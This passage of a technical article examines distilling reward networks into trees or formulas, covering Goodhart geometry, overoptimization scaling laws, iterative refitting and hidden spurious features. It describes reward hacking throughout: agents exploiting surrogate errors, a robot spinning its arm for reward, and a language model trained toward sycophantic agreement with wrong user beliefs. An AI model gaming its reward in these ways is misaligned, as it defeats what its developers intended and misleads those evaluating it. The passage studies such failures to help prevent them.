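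Distilled policies also run into unfamiliar states, but mostly by accident. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, explain that a tree that imitates a network's actions can reach states the network never visited, where it makes further mistakes. If the tree errs on a fraction ε of the network's own states, its extra loss over *T* steps can grow as *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 200 steps, that limit is 400, more than the 200 steps it could get wrong. A reward surrogate carries an additional risk because training pushes the agent toward whatever the surrogate scores highly.

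*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this process geometrically. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. The paper represents a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. A policy's return is the sum of each entry in its list times the matching reward, so a reward defines a direction, and training moves the policy's point as far as possible in that direction.

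The network's reward, which serves as the reference, and the surrogate's reward are two directions. If the angle between them is less than 90°, a policy that starts inside the solid and follows the surrogate's direction also gains network reward at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face. The new direction may be more than 90° from the network's, and then the network's reward falls while the surrogate's keeps rising.

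A small case shows both stages. An agent divides its time among states A, B and C, and starts with a third in each:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Surrogate's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two directions are only about 22° apart. Following the surrogate, the agent reduces its time in A to 0, which leaves 47% of its time in B and 53% in C. At that point, its average network reward has risen from 0.57 to 0.84. After that it can only shift time from B to C, which the surrogate rewards, until it spends all its time in C and its network reward falls to 0.7.

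A policy usually reaches many faces of the feasible region during training, and at each one it may turn in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that this risk grows as training goes on and is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. They tested pairs of randomly generated rewards in small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Distilled surrogates are not random rewards, so this figure doesn't show how often they would cause the same pattern. Still, an imperfect proxy can be harmless, as it was in most of these experiments.

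The worked tree is a hard case for this account. If all 1,000 states count equally and the agent can move freely between them, the angle between the tree and the network is only about 8°. A small angle makes a fall less likely, but one corner of the solid can still be very bad. In a comment on the accompanying blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the geometry misses the main problem. In the standard examples, the proxy fails completely in some new situation rather than being slightly off, as when people farmed snakes to collect a reward for dead ones. One of the paper's authors replied that two rewards can seem close on the behaviour people have seen and still be far apart in angle, because the angle counts unseen states too. This reply works better for the snake farm, where the new situation covers many states,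 than for a single upside-down tray.

### When a good fit guarantees a good policy

Wentworth also gives the simplest guarantee. If the surrogate is within ε of the network in every state, an agent that maximises the surrogate loses at most 2ε per step, as measured by the network, because the surrogate can undervalue the best behaviour by at most ε and overvalue a worse one by at most ε. The worked tree is off by 1.99 in one state, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 3.98 per step, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 2.

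Builders usually know only the average error on their sample. This also gives a guarantee, but it depends on *K*, the visiting factor from the EPIC bound, counted here over states. If the average absolute error is ε, the agent loses at most 2*K*ε per step. The tree's average error is only 0.004, but its agent spends 98% of its discounted time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the sample, so *K* is at least 980 and the limit is at least 7.8.

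The EPIC bound from Gleave and colleagues is hard to use because of its assumptions. Its constant *K* must hold at every time step. A sample that covers all transitions evenly always meets this condition, but *K* can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 50,000 for a 10×10 grid with five actions. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out the impossible ones, which keeps *K* smaller. Calculating *K* exactly requires the two optimal policies, and a builder who had those could compare their returns directly. Skalse and colleagues add that the bound limits the absolute loss without relating it to the reward available in the task, so a small loss may still be most of what an agent could have earned.

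Wide coverage therefore restores the guarantee only if the error is also very small. In the worked example, every state is in the sample and *K* is at most 1,000. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step, the average error would have to fall from 0.004 to 0.00005. A fourth leaf for the odd state would reduce the error to 0.

The other way to recover a guarantee is to stop the policy from moving far from the sampled behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that a proxy reward has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy. They measure how far a new policy has moved by the χ² divergence, which averages over the new policy's steps how many times more often it visits each state and action than the base policy did, and subtracts 1. Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng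 (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter one:

$$\text{improvement} \ge r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

*G* is the improvement in the proxy, and both improvements are per step, in standard deviations of the reward on the base policy's data. The two theorems give the same condition for the improvement to be guaranteed positive, $G > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.

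Here the network serves as the true reward, the tree as the proxy, and the sample as the base policy. The network and the tree have a correlation of 0.99. An agent that moves to the top leaf and spreads its time evenly over all 200 states visits each one five times as often as the sample did, so χ² is 4. The theorem guarantees that the agent's average network reward rises by at least 0.45, and it actually rises by 0.55. For the agent that settles in the −1 state, χ² is about 960. The theorem then allows the network's reward to fall by as much as 1.42 per step, and it does fall by 1.42, so a rare exception in a leaf produces almost exactly the theorem's worst case.

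Neither theorem covers states that the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward in those states can be arbitrarily bad without changing the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea by adding a penalty on divergence from the base policy to the training reward. Their proxies were hand-written rewards and a small reward model, not distilled trees. In a simulator for treating diabetes, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The base policy scored −72.6 on the true reward, and training on the proxy alone lowered the score to −599. Adding a penalty on the χ² divergence of states and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. A penalty on differences in actions alone gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy, because tiny reductions in insulin add up to very different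 blood sugar levels. They report each method at its best penalty strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward. Someone who replaces a network with a surrogate could at least use the network in place of the true reward to choose the strength.

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training early instead. Given a limit on the angle between the two rewards, their rule stops as soon as some reward within that limit could start to fall. It prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

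Training may also never encounter the errors. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the standard way to train language models with a reward, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They prove that wrong rewards on outputs the starting model almost never produces have a negligible effect, because each output's influence on training is proportional to its probability. Wrong rewards below the starting model's average reward are usually harmless too, since training moves away from those outputs.

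This limits the pessimistic argument, but the proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and the protection requires the affected outputs to start with a total probability that shrinks exponentially with training time. With typical constants set to 1 and a maximum reward error of 2, that probability must be below about 1 in 2 million to keep the final model within 1% of where the correct reward would take it. After twice as much training, the threshold is about 1 in 50 billion. A bad answer that starts at 1%, as in the earlier example of a mistaken judge, is far too common for the protection to apply.

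When a surrogate replaces the reward network, the errors that matter most are on the inputs that the surrogate scores highest and the agent can easily reach. In the worked example, refitting the surrogate on the states a trained agent reaches would expose the −1 state immediately. An agent trained on the new surrogate may find another exception, so builders would have to repeat the process.

### Simplified language models that fail on new data

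The clearest experimental evidence of a fidelity gap on new data comes from language models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the matching closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. They then simplified the attention layer that finds the open bracket, keeping only the few directions in which its internal vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

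With only four directions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Someone studying the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A simplified model can also outperform the original. Another simplification made the layer attend to one earlier bracket and ignore all others. It needed no data to fit, and it matched the original even on new patterns. But when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right only about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so the two no longer matched.

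Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single component lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a new language. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap.

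They suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data and drops weaker ones that matter only in unfamiliar cases. Fitting on a wider range of data might partly help, but a weak feature could still drop out. The same could happen with reward surrogates, because CART and symbolic regression also favour whatever explains the most variation. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers studied language models and simplified one internal part at a time, whereas a distilled tree replaces the whole network.

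### A formula that generalised better than its network

In at least one case the surrogate outperformed the network outside the training data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network to predict how dense the universe is around a clump of dark matter, using the masses, positions and velocities of neighbouring clumps. The network computes a number for each pair of neighbours, adds these up, and turns the sum into a prediction. They fitted a formula to each of these steps and joined the formulas together. To test generalisation, they held back the 20% of clumps in the densest surroundings:

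| Average error | Training data | Held-back dense clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula did worse than the network on the training data but much better on the dense clumps. Fitting it with or without those clumps gave the same form of equation.

The formula is the better choice for predicting densities. By the same reasoning, a short formula distilled from a reward network might be a better training signal than the network, if the reward people want has a short form. Cranmer and colleagues are hopeful because simple mathematics describes the physical world well, but there is less reason to expect it to describe human preferences well.

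For an audit, the formula's greater accuracy than the network is a defect, as Bewley warned. All four errors in the table measure accuracy, not fidelity to the network. On the dense clumps, the network is off by 0.142 on average and the formula by 0.0892, so the two must differ by at least 0.053 on average. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the formula's constants to the original data instead of the network's outputs, which is sensible for prediction but makes the formula a less exact record of what the network computes.

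Rocha and colleagues argue that a model works outside its data only if it has the same structure as the process that generated the data. One of their networks, trained on samples of *x*² between −1 and 4, was off by up to 0.27 inside that range because it approximates the curve with straight pieces. Distilling it into the formula *x*² would recover the true function, but a reader couldn't tell from the formula that the network continues in a straight line after 4. Similarly, someone who read only the dark-matter formula would expect the network to be accurate in dense regions, where its error more than doubles.

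## What happens when an agent is trained on the surrogate?

Nobody appears to have trained an agent on a tree or formula distilled from a reward network. Researchers have trained language models and image generators on other surrogates for a reward model. Most are neural networks, which people can't read. One is a one-line formula, but its builders set it by hand.

### Small networks in place of a large one

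Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the answer in each pair that the gold model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each small model and scored the new answers with the gold model. The gold model corresponds to the reward network *N*, and each small model to a surrogate *g* fitted to pairwise preferences, although none of these surrogates was readable.

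They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the surrogate scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To compare the two, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed these curves:

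$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the surrogate's errors reduce it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the surrogate's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

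An example with invented numbers shows why β matters. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 1,400 answers, and the gain is 1.25. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak comes at the best of about 12 answers and the gain is only 0.63. Picking the best of 1,400 would then bring the gold score back to where it started.

Larger surrogates had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues also trained two models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but these did barely better than chance and were left out. This is discouraging for a tree with 20 leaves, though the comparison is loose because the small models had to work from raw text and a tree would start from ready-made features.

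Surrogates of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that more data raised the gold score. Training on four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. A builder who distils a network can get as many labels as they like, so the surrogate is limited by the size cap they set to keep it readable.

They suggest two reasons why the gold score falls short of the surrogate's. First, if the surrogate equals the gold score plus random noise, optimisation partly selects for the noise. For example, when the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of any apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind reduces the gain but never makes the gold score fall. Second, the surrogate's rule no longer holds for answers unlike those in the training data, and they attribute the fall mainly to this.

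### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and surrogates with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of the gold rewards, and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* = 1 and *K* is large, the gain is at most 3.9σ for *M* = 1,000 and 5.4σ for *M* = 1,000,000. The amount of optimisation worth doing also grows only with the logarithm of the data.

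In the experiments, the best gain grew with the square root of log *M* as *M* went from 600 to 300,000. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest surrogates about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

The proof uses only the fact that the data depend on the rewards of the compared responses, so it should also apply when a builder records the network's exact scores. But it assumes that one response's reward gives no information about any other's, which is false for a network that computes something simple. For example, if the network adds up four weighted inputs and a constant, five well-chosen scores are enough to recover it exactly.

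*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, and that smaller models rely more heavily on simple features, such as answer length, when they extrapolate.

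### A reward that looks only at length

Length can replace a learned reward surprisingly well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They then repeated the training with the reward

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

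*L* is a target length of 156, 250 or 120 tokens (word fragments). The reward is highest at that length and falls off equally for shorter and longer responses. The reward formula is fully readable, but Singhal and colleagues chose it by hand and did not fit it to the reward model.

They also tried the formula without the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. As a further check, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Language models acting as judges compared each result with the starting model:

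| Share of comparisons won | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length formula, no penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On these scores the formula does as well as the network it replaced. Within a batch, the learned rewards correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. A linear function of length would therefore have an R² of only about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.45, so a surrogate with mediocre fidelity can produce an agent that wins as often as one trained on the network.

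Models that win equally often can still behave differently. On WebGPT, answers averaged 230 tokens from the model trained on the learned reward, 118 from the one trained on the formula, and 100 from the starting model. The longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and still lost slightly more often than they won, so the judges were not just rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding and pushes the model towards more descriptive answers. If so, part of the improvement came from the penalty, and someone who read only the formula would not have predicted it.

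This also qualifies a finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty helped no more than stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. A penalty probably matters more when the surrogate's score depends on very little of the answer.

### A surrogate that is easier to learn from

Image generators usually turn noise into a picture over many steps, and faster versions take only two. Reinforcement learning works poorly on the fast versions because it learns from random variation, which the second step doesn't add. Small changes after the first step can also change the reward drastically.

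Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, get round this with a surrogate. Their method, LaSRO, uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a neural network to pairs of images ranked by the target reward. This surrogate scores the generator's compressed version of each image. Its output changes smoothly, so they can calculate directly how to change the generator to raise the score. They alternate between improving the generator and refitting the surrogate on the generator's new images.

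One of Jia and colleagues' targets was Image Reward, a model of which pictures people prefer. On prompts from a separate collection, LaSRO raised a two-step generator's score from 0.781 to 0.998, while three competing methods reached between 0.821 and 0.836. Image Reward itself produced these scores, so they measure how well the surrogate passed on what the target rewards. LaSRO also beat training on Image Reward's own gradient, so a surrogate can be a better training signal than its target even when the target does the scoring. Jia and colleagues think LaSRO did better partly because their surrogate tolerates noise in the target.

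LaSRO's surrogate is no more readable than its target. A hard decision tree could not replace the surrogate, because the tree's output is constant within each leaf and so has zero gradient there. A smooth formula could, but its inputs would be compressed image codes that a reader could not interpret.

### Refitting on the states the agent reaches

LaSRO's alternation is an example of a general repair loop. For a distilled reward it would run as follows:

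1. Fit the surrogate to the network's rewards on a sample of states.
2. Train an agent on the surrogate.
3. Run the agent and query the network on the states it reaches.
4. Add these states to the sample, refit, and return to step 2.

The idea comes from imitation learning, where a program copies an expert's actions. Like the distilled policies described earlier, the program can drift into states that the expert never visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) addressed this with DAgger (dataset aggregation) and tested it on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In each round, DAgger runs the current learner, records what the expert would have done in the states the learner reached, and refits the learner on all the data so far (*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

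Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees in a method called VIPER. The expert is a trained neural policy. VIPER also uses the network's estimates of the return from each action, and samples each state in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the return from the network's own choice minus the return from the worst action. For example, if the pole is about to fall and a wrong push costs 150 steps, that state appears 75 times as often as one where a wrong push costs 2. CART then spends its splits where mistakes are expensive.

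VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger. In the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes (tests and leaves), while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

The loop needs one change to work for rewards. It finds states that the surrogate overrates, because the agent visits them, but it can miss states that the surrogate underrates. In the earlier example of a robot's speed, an agent trained on the tree has no reason to go faster than 1.5 metres per second, so the loop may never query the network at the speeds the network rewards most. VIPER avoids this problem by running the network's own policy in the first round. A builder of reward surrogates could likewise train one agent on the network and add the states it visits to the sample.

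Li and colleagues object that the loop lets states reached only by the learner affect the tree's structure. The original network may never reach these states, so the tree can become less consistent with it. The extra states are still worth having for a reward surrogate, because they are where an agent exploits the surrogate's errors, but they take up leaves that would otherwise describe the network's ordinary behaviour.

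### How much repeated refitting helps

Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that if α and β stay the same in every round of the loop, and the total distance *d* is split evenly over *k* rounds, the gold score will be β*d* log *k* higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, and going from three to four adds only 0.29β*d*.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and neural surrogates of 70 or 160 million. In each round they collected new comparisons on the current policy's answers and trained a new surrogate. With a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method they tried. These results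 fit the prediction of shrinking gains but don't test it directly, since their most reliable version restarted the policy from the beginning each round.

The details of the loop made a large difference. Training each surrogate on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Continuing training from the previous round's policy was risky, because a policy that had exploited one surrogate often failed to recover under the next.

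Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of all the surrogates trained so far, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested for a single round. At 70 million parameters the average was no better than the newest surrogate alone, though it improved a good deal at 160 million. If the surrogates were trees, averaging would leave the reader with four to read instead of one.

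### Choosing which outputs to query

Dandapanthula and colleagues, whose mistaken judge appeared earlier, worked out in October 2026 which outputs to label before correcting a surrogate. Labels on the original model's outputs rarely reach the bad answers that the surrogate overrates. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from *p*, the probability of each output after training on the current surrogate. It then calculates how probable that output could become if the surrogate had underrated it by some amount *s*:

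$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-\beta s}}$$

Here β is the strength of the training, as in their earlier formula. Outputs receive labels in proportion to the value of this expression. For example, with β = 4 and *s* = 1, three outputs whose probabilities after training are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 receive 49%, 34% and 17% of the labels. In their theory, this choice minimises the worst-case gap between the labelled outputs and what training might produce, provided that the true reward lies within a set distance of the surrogate.

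The repair was tested on notes that a language model writes from conversations between doctors and patients. The surrogate was another language model with a written list of criteria for a complete note, and it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger model labelled eight notes in place of the physician, and a further model rewrote the criteria based on those labels. This is the most readable surrogate that anyone has put through such a repair, although a neural network still applies the criteria.

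| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Criteria corrected on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Criteria corrected on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second test, a judge rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer. Training on that judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the original model's answers, but was 2.1% after 256 envelope labels.

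The repair loop, which labels the surrogate-trained model's answers, was not enough when the surrogate overrated several bad answers by different amounts. Presumably the model settles on the most overrated answer, so the others go unlabelled until a later round. Repeated rounds were left to future work.

Envelope sampling reduces the number of labels needed, but labels from a reward network take little compute. In the second test, finding every answer took about 450 envelope samples, compared with over 14,000 ordinary ones, and a network can easily label either number. For a distilled reward, the larger saving would come from needing fewer rounds, because each round requires training a new agent.

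### What the loop costs in readability

Every repair makes the tree bigger. Isolating a small region inside a leaf can take two tests per input, one on either side, so a single exception in CartPole, which has four inputs, may need eight. Kalra and Brown found even a tree with 15 tests hard to follow. VIPER's perfect Pong tree has 384 tests. Its tree for a simulated running robot has 4,878 and still earned slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189. Bastani and colleagues accepted trees this large because they wanted a computer to be able to check them, not a person to read them.

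Some faults in a distilled tree can be fixed with a small change. A verification program found that a small VIPER tree for a simplified Pong could make the paddle oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The neural policy did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the tree never loses. One test was enough because the faulty region was easy to describe.

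*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, so better fitting could avoid some of the trees' growth. But more rounds won't help much if the network's function is hard to approximate with a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) similarly argues that a tree policy performs poorly when it approximates the expert poorly.

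The builder can instead cap the tree's size. A leaf for a new exception may then have to replace the leaf for an older one, and the next agent can exploit the old fault again. With a formula, refitting the constants to correct one region also changes the output elsewhere.

### When to replace the network

Speed is a good reason to replace a network if the surrogate's inputs are already available. A tree that takes CartPole's four numbers as input needs almost no computation, and LaSRO saves time by not decoding each image. With chatbots, most of this time saving is lost because another network has to produce the readable inputs, such as the predicted ratings used by Min Li's tree.

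A developer who replaces a slow network with a surrogate can still use the network to score a few hundred of the agent's states at intervals. They can plot these scores as Gao and colleagues did and stop training when the scores begin to fall. Developers whose only reference is human judgement can rarely collect enough judgements to do this.

A tree also makes faults easier to trace and check. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could move before a Pong policy changed its action. The check took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural policy, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The same kind of check should work on a reward tree.

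The case for replacing a neural reward model with a surrogate is strongest when someone wants to remove a faulty feature. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the preference for length from neural reward models. On WebGPT, balancing the lengths in the training data cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Adding a length penalty to the reward made training fail on two of the three data sets. If the surrogate is a weighted sum, a developer can delete the length term. The WebGPT figures suggest that little would be left, but the developer would see that before training anything.

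Replacing the network with a surrogate is most likely to do harm when the surrogate is small, training moves the agent far from its starting behaviour, and nobody checks the results against the network. The repair loop can also make a replacement worse, because it also copies the network's mistakes. In the robot example, the tree was fairly harmless to train on because it gave no extra reward for extreme speed. The network does give that reward, and once the tree has been refit to match it, an agent trained on the tree will drive the robot as fast as it can.

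## Can a simple surrogate hide a feature the network relies on?

A spurious feature is an input that predicts reward in the training data but isn't what people care about. Finding such features is a main reason to audit a reward network, yet a surrogate can leave one out and still match the network closely. This can happen in three ways:

- The surrogate never had the feature as an input. Min Li's trees, for example, could test only the five qualities that people had rated.
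- The feature hardly affects the network's output in the sample, so the fitting method prunes it. A CartPole tree can lose the cart's position like this.
- A legitimate feature that nearly always agrees with the spurious one takes its place.

Replacement is the hardest to notice, because the surrogate then describes the reward people wanted.

### When a legitimate feature takes its place

Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf, and a lamp lights when a sensor detects a cup there. In these invented numbers, the network gives 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, wherever the cups are. A builder samples 1,000 states and fits a tree with one test, which checks for a cup on the shelf:

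| Cup on shelf | Lamp | Sampled states | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 495 | 1 | 0.99 |
| No | Off | 495 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Yes | Off | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| No | On | 5 | 1 | 0.01 |

The tree's outputs, rounded to 0 or 1, match the network's in 99% of the states, and R² is 0.96 even without rounding. The tree is wrong in every state where the cup and the lamp don't match. An auditor who read the tree would approve the network, but an agent trained on the network would find the easiest way to light the lamp, such as holding its hand in front of the sensor.

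If the tree had an accurate lamp input, CART would split on it, because that split leaves no error. CART may split on the cup instead for several reasons. The person building the tree may have offered only inputs that seemed meaningful and left out the lamp. The sample may contain no state where the lamp and cup disagree, in which case the two splits tie and the software picks one arbitrarily. With a disagreement rate of 1%, this happens in 37% of samples of 100 states. The tree's lamp reading may also be inaccurate. If the network works from a camera image and the tree's lamp reading is wrong 2% of the time, the cup predicts the network's output better than the reading does. Adding a test on the reading to either leaf would remove only 0.6% of the original variation, so pruning would probably remove the test.

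A larger sample doesn't help if the two features always occur together during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. A reward network trained on such data could have the same fault, and a tree that tests for the coin would still match it perfectly on that data.

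### What the grid-world network had learned

Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network on an expert's moves in a grid world, placing the goal at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner at the start of each episode. The network gave a high reward whenever no goal block was visible. On the usual transitions, this rule agrees with one that rewards the agent for being on the goal. Michaud and colleagues did not fit a surrogate, but a tree that tests whether the agent is on the goal would have matched the network closely on the expert's moves and looked correct.

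The researchers' first clue was a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The true rule depends on the picture from before the move, which shows where the goal was, but the network hardly used it. The map did not show what the network computed from the other pixels, so the researchers then tested pictures made by hand. In one, the agent stood on one of two goals. The true reward there is 1, but the network gave about 0.

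In a new grid with a goal in both corners, the wrong rule did little harm. The network gave about 0 at a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, and agents trained on these rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. A different change could do much more harm. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The network would reward the agent for reaching the object, but the agent would get no true reward.

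They also trained networks to predict the points in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network's output depended most consistently on the score display. Seaquest updates the display as it awards points, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates its display one step later, and its network depended most on the ball. When they removed the score from Seaquest, the network's output became much noisier, though agents trained on it still earned 540 points, against 934 for agents trained on the true reward. A surrogate whose inputs were game events, such as an enemy being hit, could have matched the original Seaquest network without revealing that the network depended on the score.

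### Accurate rewards that fail in training

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how much damage spurious features can do in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. For each task, they used the true reward to pick the better recording in each of 52,326 pairs, trained a reward network on these preferences, and then trained agents on the network's rewards.

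| Task | New preferences predicted correctly | Success of agents trained on the network | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On every task, the network gave a higher return to its own agents than to the successful ones, so the fault was in the reward and not in the agents' training.

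In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the network had learned a small positive weight on speed. That weight hardly mattered for the recorded movements, but the spinning was faster than any of them.

A simple surrogate could easily drop a feature that has a small weight in the network. Suppose a network computes −distance + 0.05 × speed, and the two inputs are unrelated in the sample, each with a standard deviation of 1. Speed accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in reward. The formula "−distance" has an R² of 0.9975 and is shorter, so most builders would choose it. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 earns an extra 5 from the network at every step, as much as it would for moving five units closer to the target.

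The feeding network used a legitimate feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but its reward depended on the signed difference instead of the distance. The two agree when the spoon is in front of the mouth, where nearly all the recorded approaches took place, but the signed difference keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth. The network therefore gave its highest rewards for moving the spoon behind the person's head. Someone building a surrogate would naturally use "distance from the mouth" as an input, and the resulting tree would hide the error by rewarding the spoon for getting close to the mouth.

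A surrogate with ready-made inputs can also make it look as if a network learned a concept that it never learned. In the scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the network all the measurements that define a successful scratch, and it still did not learn to reward one. Agents did much better once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. A tree with that input might match the original network on the sampled recordings, even though the network had no rule for scratches.

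Better accuracy on preferences did not solve the problem. Some networks that predicted 99.5% of validation preferences led to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data that predicted 98.5%. The EPIC distance also depended on which transitions were used to measure it. Networks trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than networks trained on clean ones when measured on the transitions used for reward learning, but further from it on the transitions that agents reached in training. A builder who compares surrogates only on the network's training data could likewise rank them wrongly.

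Tien and colleagues also removed an input that mattered, the feeding network's information about the food. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The network had put more weight on the spoon's position, and on a joint angle and two parts of the robot's action that were unrelated to the true reward. A surrogate with a missing input may likewise show a dependence on another input that the network ignores.

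### Looking for a pattern in the errors

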